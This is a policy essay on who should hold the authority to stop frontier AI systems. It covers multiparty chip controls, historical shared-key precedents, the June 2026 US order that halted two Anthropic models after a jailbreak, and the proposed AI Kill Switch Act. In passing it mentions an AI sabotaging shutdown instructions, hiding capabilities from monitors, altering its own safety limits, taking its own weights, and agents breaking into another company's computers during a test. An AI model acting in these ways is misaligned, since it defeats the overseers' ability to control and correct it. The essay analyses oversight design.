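In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) calls this kind of divided control "akin to distributing a veto". Sastry and colleagues warn that although nobody could start a risky training run alone, everyone with a veto would have enormous power over a technology that others want. They point out that well-meant vetoes have often blocked progress, sometimes towards the goals they were supposed to serve. They call the idea speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it.

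The signatories would also have to know what they were approving, but the project might not want to tell eight foreign governments how it trains its models. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof might show that a training run stayed within an agreed amount of computing power, but it is hard to see how one could show that the resulting model would be safe.

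In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine what might happen when the signatories disagree. In their design, a second processor in a tamper-resistant case checks that each AI chip follows a set of rules. The rules expire after perhaps three months, and every "approver", probably a major state or bloc, must sign the next set. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, all the chips would lock.

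An approver could refuse to sign until the others made concessions. If it had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips, it could shut down everyone else's chips and keep using its own. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. With only three approvers, two could still threaten the third. And if an extension needed too few signatures, a small group could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Signing devices built to approve only one set of rules for any period might prevent this, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

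In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of multiparty control and gave it the lowest of four feasibility ratings. It was still unclear who should sign, how long a chip should wait for a signatory who did not answer, and how much delay the signatures would add. Work on the tamper-resistant processors received about $4 million in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype of the processors that month. According to *Can hardware save us from software*, the devices were not ready for use and no project was still active.

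Companies and legislators have concentrated on finding chips instead. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia said it would make certain overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips, and in November the US Senate was considering it for its annual defence bill. Nvidia's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

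Location checks would help catch smugglers, but they wouldn't let anyone turn a chip off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill does not mandate kill switches and forbids features that could disable a chip without due process. Chips that nine governments could control jointly would probably be years away even if the governments agreed tomorrow.

### Two keys for one missile

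States have shared control of dangerous machines before. Between 1959 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England. Britain owned the missiles and the United States owned the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so a launch required both governments.

NATO has a looser arrangement for aircraft. The United States stores nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries, whose pilots would drop some of them in a war. American troops guard the bombs, and the president has to authorise their release. NATO says its members would also have to give political approval, and a host government could refuse to send its aircraft.

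These vetoes cover only the shared weapons. Britain could block a launch of the Thor missiles but had no say over American missiles in Wyoming. The founders of an AI project would have the same problem if the United States ran a separate frontier system, which is why MacAskill combines the shared keys with limits on training outside the project.

Early NATO practice also showed that a formal right to refuse can mean little. In 1960 a visiting delegation from the US Congress found allied aircraft on alert, loaded with American bombs. At one base, almost the only safeguard was a young American sentry with a rifle, whom a determined ally could have overpowered. Such reports helped persuade President Kennedy to put coded locks on the weapons. Foreign inspectors at an American data centre would be in much the same position as that sentry unless the chips would run only with the inspectors' permission.

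### The internet's key-holders

Civilians share a key too. When someone types in a web address, the domain name system looks up the numerical address of the right machine. A master cryptographic key at the top of the system lets computers check that the answer is genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps the key in secure devices at one site in California and another in Virginia.

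Each site has seven volunteers from the international technical community. They hold the keys to safe-deposit boxes containing the smartcards that activate the device, and at least three of them must take part to activate it. Seven more people hold parts of a backup, and five of them can restore it together. About four times a year, volunteers and staff hold a ceremony on camera, following a detailed script, to sign the working keys for the next few months. The signatures expire, so if the ceremonies stopped, many computers would eventually reject the system's answers and large parts of the internet would become unreachable for their users.

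The ceremony nearly failed twice in 2020, for mundane reasons. In February a safe would not open, and the participants waited several days while a locksmith drilled into it. In April the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Some sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff signed nine months of working keys instead of the usual three. The internet kept working only because the volunteers trusted the staff and let one organisation do work that the rules normally divide among several people.

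An AI project could copy the script, the cameras and the habit of signing early. But both sites are in the United States, so the volunteers protect the key much better against mistakes and dishonest insiders than against the US government. They also rarely have a reason to refuse, since nobody at the ceremony wants the internet to stop, whereas the founders of an AI project would sometimes disagree about whether to shut the system down.

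### Votes that expire and vetoes that don't

When the original Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of other members with 12.5 percentage points of the vote. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever.

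A voting requirement that falls with time is a clever way to break deadlock, though Intelsat seldom needed it because members made most decisions unanimously. It would suit decisions about an AI project's budget, but it would be a mistake for decisions about restarting a system that some founders thought dangerous, because the United States could wait 60 days and then look for one or two friendly governments.

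Intelsat's members also agreed to renegotiate the terms. Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, no country could have more than 40% of the votes. MacAskill likewise wants his arrangement to be temporary, with new terms no later than five years after AGI or by 2045. The United States accepted a smaller share in Intelsat because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to do so with AI if its lead is growing, and a country that already had AGI on its soil would have little reason to give up votes.

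The United Nations Security Council is the usual example of the danger of vetoes. A substantive decision needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. The veto protects whatever is already in place, including the Council's own past decisions. In 1990 the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq without an end date, so either the United States or Britain could block their removal for years after other members wanted to relax them.

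A time limit reverses the effect of a veto. When permission to run a system has to be renewed, for example, a veto stops the system instead of keeping it running. The Council built a time limit into its 2015 resolution on the nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported a serious violation, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. An AI treaty could similarly let a complaint from two founders halt the system within an hour unless six voted to keep it running. But Russia and China rejected the renewed sanctions as invalid, and a host that considered a stop order invalid might ignore it.

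Posner and Sykes's *Voting rules in international organizations* finds all the major voting systems unsatisfactory because it is hard to make collective decisions efficiently while protecting each member's legitimate interests. Doing both is somewhat easier for an off-switch, since stopping and restarting can have different voting rules.

### One laboratory for the world

An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would give a single, highly secure facility a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would require cloud providers to refuse any training run above a set size, and would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to non-member countries. The facility would have no internet connection and would be in a geographically and politically neutral place.

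Stopping a system would be physically much simpler at the facility, because there would be one building to reach and no authorised copies elsewhere. No member would have half the machines in its own territory. The facility would face less pressure to keep going because it would have no lawful competitors. If it could not prove its current models safe, it would stop building until it had new evidence.

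The same concentration causes the drawbacks. A fire, a spy or a corrupt director could affect all of the world's advanced AI at once. A small neutral host could not easily defend the building if a large member tried to take it. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralisation might slow safety research, and consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They want a way to abort training at the first sign of dangerous capabilities, but do not propose a voting rule or say who would give the order.

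The monopoly would also be hard to maintain. A limit on computing power works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of it, so Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit over time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the necessary computing power shrinks, finding hidden facilities is the first part of such an agreement to fail, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Even a perfect off-switch at the official laboratory would not shut down a system running in a hidden facility.

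### Deadlock

Nine governments could easily fail to agree while an AI system did damage. MacAskill lists bureaucracy among his main worries, and a footnote to the newsletter version says he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the proposal. His answer is to give the other countries influence over only a few decisions and let the United States handle the rest from day to day. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as the core idea.

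Leaving budgets and routine updates out of the shared decisions is sensible, because a project that had to consult nine cabinets about every change would soon find ways to avoid consulting them. Stopping and restarting should be shared decisions, though, and it is not clear that they currently are. If two founders are enough to order a stop, disagreement among the others cannot prevent it. Deadlock would then mostly delay restarts, which is tolerable for a research system but much less so for one that protects a power grid.

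Aarne and Petrie suggest that the founders could have vetoes over chips used for frontier research, while chips that run approved models for the public would follow simpler rules and keep working during a dispute. They add that some people might even welcome deadlock over research, believing that work with such consequences for everyone should go ahead only if all the major parties consent. Separate rules would not help if the alarm were about an approved model that hospitals already used.

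### When the host walks out

A country that wanted sole control could sign the treaty, wait for the project to succeed and then seize the machines. Its allies could retaliate by withholding chipmaking supplies. The Netherlands makes the equipment that prints the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that goes into them. MacAskill sees threats to withhold such supplies as a way to persuade the United States to join, and they might also discourage it from leaving. Aarne and Petrie argue that a state could escape controls built into the chips only by making new chips without those controls. That would take time, and no state currently has the whole supply chain at home.

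But an embargo on new chips would not stop the host from using the chips it already has. If those chips could run an AI system that would give the host a decisive military advantage, it might not care about losing future deliveries. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments in that case. Unless the chips need foreign permission to run, the allies' keys would mainly make a seizure more visible and give the host's own officials a clear treaty violation to object to. That may deter a government that is only tempted to seize the system, but probably not one that has already decided to.

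Sharing the project also creates more opportunities for theft. A reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* objected that a multilateral project might find it hard or impossible to keep the technology from spreading, and thought this alone could make it a bad idea. Splitting the key protects the stored weights well, because a spy would need shares from six governments. Running copies would be easier to steal, and a shared project would keep them in more buildings.

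### Countries without a key

The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but doubts that the United States would accept a much broader one. Countries that stayed out and obeyed the rules would get a share of the profits, limited access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could join, but not as a founder, so it would have neither access to the kill switches nor a share of the key.

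Dividends are a poor substitute for a say in whether a dangerous system keeps running, since a catastrophe would also harm the countries that received them. One remedy is to give those countries a shared key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as a single approver. If such a bloc became a tenth holder under a rule that any two holders can stop the system, the false-stop rate in the earlier example would rise only from 7.1% to 8.6%. The founders could give the bloc this key without letting it run or direct anything. They would still worry that a rival might gain influence over the bloc's vote, but the rival would also need to persuade a founder to stop the system.

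## Courts and legislatures

Like a foreign prime minister, federal judges and senators are possible holders of the off-switch whom an American president cannot dismiss. Judges normally serve for life, and senators answer to their voters. Both belong to the country that runs the system, so giving them a say would not put part of its defences in foreign hands. But they are slow to act, because judges usually wait for someone to bring a case and legislators wait for a majority.

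A court could approve a run in advance, much as a judge signs a search warrant. It could also uphold or lift a stop that someone else has ordered, or order a stop when the executive has refused to. While the court deliberates, the system stays off in the first two cases but keeps running in the third.

In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models without asking either a court or Congress.

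### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a 24-hour scramble followed.

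At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

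Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice, effective immediately, that a company needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this one's breadth unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had made its own assessment.

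The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, known weaknesses. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

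On 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models, technical staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. Some of this built on work already under way.

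Lutnick therefore held both stop authority and run authority. Stopping took an afternoon, but restarting took 18 days, and during that time the company had a strong incentive to agree to what the government wanted.

### An order without a standard

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government's legal authority plausible. Export law covers technology as well as goods, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds that this rule fits model weights best. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to its servers and get answers back, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote services like this. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to them.

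Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. One rule the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered every foreigner and named no such use. The export rules for foreigners inside the United States also exclude a program's compiled code, even though an engineer can sometimes, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. That exclusion weakens an argument Commerce might make, that rivals can copy a model by asking it enough questions.

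Rozenshtein's main criticism would apply even if Commerce had the authority to issue the order. He calls it a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". No published standard specified how serious a jailbreak had to be, what evidence the government needed or what repair would end the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic a few months earlier. Without a standard, nobody outside the department could tell whether the letter was motivated by concern about cyberattacks or by retaliation against Anthropic.

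Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes legal software, sued the government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The controls ended a week later. Legion dropped the case, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the order.

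Legion would have struggled to get a ruling by continuing its case. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an earlier appeal over export licences because the government had already dealt with the applications, which left the broader legal question unanswered. Judges sometimes make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to recur, but a small company that has its service back has little reason to keep paying lawyers. Congress has also exempted export controls from the usual law on challenging agency decisions (statute text on govinfo). A plaintiff can still argue that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution, but cannot use the usual argument that the agency acted arbitrarily.

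### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether to order a shutdown, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need either to agree.

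The secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds, and structured testing does not count:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
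- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Concealment and loss of control could justify an order before anyone was hurt. But a system that obeyed a terrorist's instructions perfectly might not qualify for one until people had died, and perhaps not even then, depending on whose intentions counted.

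It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered either of the episodes that prompted it. In the Fable jailbreak, people got round a model's safeguards, but there were no reported deaths and no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. In the other episode, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this break-in began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside testing. A government lawyer could reply that the agents left the test when they entered somebody else's computers.

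If the secretary orders a shutdown, the company must comply as soon as practicable and warn its users where it can. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days of the order. It apparently doesn't have to wait for the secretary's answer, but the court has no deadline for ruling. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

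The bill sets no end date for a shutdown order and no procedure for a restart, so the system stays off if the secretary does nothing. That default is safer when an agent has escaped, but it is harsh on a company that a hostile or careless secretary has shut down, because the same secretary is the first to review the order.

Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, would instead have an order lapse if the agency responsible missed a deadline. The agency, which would be independent, would have 72 hours to examine an urgent claim before issuing a temporary order, and 30 days to publish a written determination with independent validation. To answer the objection that nobody can evaluate a frontier model in 72 hours, Rasser would have reviewers check only one specific claim against results they already had from testing the model before its release. He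 would build the agency on the government's existing testing centre, which has about 30 staff, so it would probably miss some deadlines while a model was still dangerous. His rule suits a commercial product with a disputed flaw much better than a system that has escaped its operators.

### Rival bills and other governments

In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January. Democrats had won both chambers, but President Trump had promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if they did (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties might still cooperate. Two months earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*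 (2026) had found no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation.

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on the same day. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. The secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination. The secretary could therefore act before an incident, and against an unreleased model. The bill's lowest tier covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

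The sponsors also disagree about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, while Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Trahan published an outline in November that would let states keep more protective laws, but had not released bill text by the end of the month.

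California came close to requiring an off-switch in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. The law he signed a year later requires these developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but it gives the state no power to order a shutdown. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In Britain the most general power probably comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency. Parliament did not write it with AI in mind, and ministers did not use it even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

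### A system the state runs for itself

None of these laws and bills is aimed at a government's own frontier system, and the Kill Switch Act appears to exclude such systems. The Act covers an organisation only if it operates the system, makes it available to a third party and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system that a defence ministry built for its own use would have no customers and no revenue.

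The Secretary of Homeland Security could redefine "covered entity" each year and would have to consider which organisations might advance AI for national security. But the bill exempts anyone who operates a system only for non-commercial purposes, and the secretary could not remove that exemption by rule. A company that rented a model to the government would probably still be covered, but coverage would probably end once the government had its own copy of the weights and ran the model itself. The EU's law has a similar gap, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

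Adding "or federal agency" to the definition would not solve the problem. The Secretary of Homeland Security would then be ordering the defense secretary, and a president who wanted the system to keep running could overrule or dismiss either of them. A fine would only move money from one government account to another. An off-switch for a state-run system therefore needs a holder outside the executive, or at least someone outside it who can force a decision.

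Agencies have been slow to settle, even among themselves, who should hold the off-switch. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026), an opinion piece, urges the government to spend less time talking about responsible AI and more "deciding who gets to stop it".

### Acting first and confirming soon

Emergency laws often let one official act immediately, provided someone else confirms the decision soon afterwards. The table compares four such laws with the Kill Switch Act.

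| Law | Who acts | Who confirms | Time allowed | If nobody confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (US) | Attorney general | A special court | Application within 7 days | Surveillance ends |
| Investigatory Powers Act, urgent warrants (UK) | Minister | Judicial commissioner | 3 working days | Warrant expires |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Ministers | Both Houses of Parliament | 7 days after ministers present the regulations | Regulations lapse |
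| War Powers Resolution (US) | President | Congress | 60 days, plus up to 30 to withdraw | President must withdraw the forces |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody, unless the company sues | No limit | System stays off |

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needs an order from a secret court before it wiretaps a suspected spy. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the wiretap first, but has to tell a judge at the time and apply to the court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops and the government generally cannot use what it collected. Congress extended the original 24-hour deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008, so a legislature that sets a short deadline may later extend it if officials find it inconvenient.

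The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court turned down only 11 of nearly 34,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012, which critics take as proof that it is a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially after the court's questions. The court may both force changes and approve too readily. The more serious weakness is that the judge usually hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, all of which judges had approved. A judge asked to approve a frontier system would depend just as heavily on what its operators chose to disclose.

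British law requires a "double lock" for the most intrusive surveillance. A minister decides to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the minister can issue a warrant alone, and the commissioner has until the end of the third working day to approve or refuse it. A refusal cancels the warrant, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected. The minister cannot renew a refused warrant.

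The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is the least encouraging of these precedents. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Presidents have sent well over a hundred reports. Only one, about the rescue of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, cited the clause that starts the 60-day clock, and by then the fighting was over. In 1999 American aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past the deadline, arguing that the operation was too limited to count as "hostilities". Members of Congress sued over both campaigns, and judges dismissed both cases because the members lacked standing.

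Presidents could ignore the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit because nothing physically stopped military operations when it ran out. An AI system's chips could be built to require a licence that expires, so they would stop running the system whatever the executive's lawyers argued. But the executive would still control the building, and might replace the chips or obtain the signing keys.

Under all four existing laws, an emergency measure ends if nobody approves it. This protects the public when the measure is a wiretap or a war, but ending an emergency stop this way would restart a system that nobody had judged safe. The British rule for urgent warrants is therefore a better model for emergency runs than for emergency stops. A minister could restart an air-defence system at night without the usual second signature, and it would shut down again after three days unless a judge approved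 the restart. For an emergency stop, the law could require a hearing within a few days and keep the system off until somebody decided. If the judge missed the deadline, the case could pass to another court.

### Why a judge may never hear the case

A plaintiff in an American federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Legion had a good claim to standing because it had lost a product it paid for. Someone who feared that a secret government system was about to escape would have a much weaker claim. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against government surveillance. They could not prove that the government was monitoring them, because secrecy kept them from finding out. A plaintiff can also lose standing during a case. The Second Circuit (2020) ordered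 the dismissal of a challenge to arms-export rules because the plaintiff was no longer at risk of injury from them.

Under the political question doctrine, judges decline to decide matters they think the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In July 1973 a federal judge ordered the military to stop bombing Cambodia. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect. Justice William Douglas revived it on 4 August, and the other members of the Supreme Court suspended it again the same day. Four days later the appeals court ruled that the question was political. The bombing ended on 15 August, the cutoff Congress had set for funding it.

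Even judges who take a case tend to defer to the military. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted part of an order that had required the Navy to switch off its sonar in training whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The justices thought the lower courts had given too little weight to officers' views about what the training required. Judges who defer to officers about a training exercise would probably hesitate to switch off an AI system that generals called essential in a crisis.

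In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, describes how AI makes security agencies harder to oversee. Secrecy already keeps legislators, judges and the public from seeing how these agencies make decisions. AI adds a second black box, because even officials with full access may not be able to explain why a system did what it did. A judge could therefore learn from a classified file what the system's operators believed, but still not know whether they were right.

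Deeks has suggested that Congress regulate the riskiest security uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action. The president has to approve a covert operation in a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases to eight leaders of Congress. The finding records who made the decision, and the reporting gives a few of the president's opponents a chance to object. They cannot veto the operation, and secrecy rules make it hard for them to share their concerns with anyone else.

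Federal judges can see classified material because of their office, and the FISA court has handled it for decades, so secrecy is a smaller obstacle for courts than it may appear. Congress could give the judge a technical adviser and let a lawyer with a security clearance argue against the government. It could also authorize certain people, such as the inspector general or a member of the project board, to ask a court to stop a system. Judges would still have to decide whether the Constitution allowed them to hear a dispute between two parts of the same government.

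### Asking the legislature first

Legislators could avoid some of these problems by requiring approval before a system starts. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress ban AI from the government functions most open to abuse unless it has approved the particular system. Candidates include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. The president would submit a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and a list of who could use it. Congress would then negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law to permit the system. Officials who deliberately deployed an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties.

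O'Keefe compares legislative approval of AI systems to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system could do the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head. Legislators cannot write rules in advance for everything such a system might do, but they can question the people who built it and refuse a system they don't trust.

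The obvious objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. O'Keefe would give Congress its own research office, with separate staff for each party and secure computers for classified tests. He does not claim this would end the gridlock, but he thinks automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. Under his proposed rule, the riskiest systems would at least stay off if Congress deadlocked. But a hostile majority could also block a useful system or demand something unrelated in return for approving it.

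O'Keefe's proposal does less to control a system that might be dangerous in itself. It would give all systems advance approval for testing and development, because agencies must build a system before Congress can examine it. A model could therefore escape during training before Congress had voted on it. Requiring a vote in advance also does not settle who would stop a system that changed after Congress approved it.

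The US Congress would find it hard to hold stop authority itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote. To change anyone's legal rights, both houses must pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. President Trump vetoed a resolution to end American involvement in the war in Yemen in 2019 and another to restrain military action against Iran in 2020. A president who wanted to keep an AI system running could veto a bill to stop it, and would need only 34 senators to sustain the veto.

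An approval that expires would put the president in a weaker position than opponents in Congress. If Congress permitted a system for one year, the president would need majorities in both houses to continue it, while opponents could stop it by winning a vote in either house. O'Keefe recommends such clauses for particularly risky systems. Congress could attach the renewal to the defence spending it already has to pass every year, but members who feared the system might then be unable to block it without also holding up soldiers' pay.

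Other constitutions give legislatures more room to intervene. German law requires parliament's consent before the government sends armed forces abroad. In an emergency the government can send them first, but it must seek approval immediately and end the deployment if parliament refuses. Parliament can also withdraw its consent later. A similar rule for a frontier system would let legislators stop it, though in a parliamentary country the government usually controls the majority whose votes would be needed.

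### Slow judges and fast ministers

Courts can act within weeks when they hurry. The Supreme Court decided the steel seizure case in 1952, less than two months after President Truman seized the mills. O'Keefe notes that a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 26 March 2026. Rasser reports that the Pentagon had imposed it that same month. That pace would be fast enough to correct an abusive stop or to review a long run, but far too slow for an engineer who sees a model copying itself.

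If the president or the defence minister is the person abusing a system, the executive may never stop it, so a court order is useful even if it takes three weeks. Defenders of executive control want to leave the decision with officials who can act in minutes, but that speed doesn't help in such a case. The executive can also act quickly without review. With the June order, Lutnick stopped two models within hours, and nobody outside the government could make him prove that he had good reasons, though he may have had them.

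A duty judge could shorten the wait. Judges already approve search warrants by telephone at night, on a sworn statement from one side. An inspector or board member could use the same procedure to request a 48-hour halt, followed by a full hearing. The judge would only have to decide whether the evidence justified a short interruption, not whether the model was dangerous. A mistaken halt would leave the system off for two days. That is too long for air defences, so the judge might be limited to isolating those systems or freezing their current versions.

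A court order still needs someone to carry it out, and on a military base the people who operate the switches work for the government that the judge has ruled against. The marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, whose head the president appoints. A technician who received conflicting orders from a judge and a general would risk their career, and perhaps prison, by obeying either.

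The law could make it easier for staff to obey a court's stop order by naming those who must carry it out and protecting them from punishment for doing so. It could also require a judge's signature, among others, to renew the system's permission to run. Some judges would object that running a machine is not a judge's work, and in the United States the Constitution might support them. Officials who knew far more about the system would also put pressure on judges at every renewal, and could say that the country's safety depended on it.

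## When rival states each run their own system

A judge may be able to order a government to stop its own system but has no power over a rival's, and neither does a president, a second officer or a project board. Shared keys apply only to the countries that have joined a project. If two rival states each run a frontier system, anyone thinking of stopping one has to consider what the other state will do in the meantime, so a country could have an excellent off-switch and still have good reasons never to use it.

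Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies this reasoning to AI development in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Defence ministers would probably find the argument at least as persuasive when deciding whether to stop their own system.

### A two-state example

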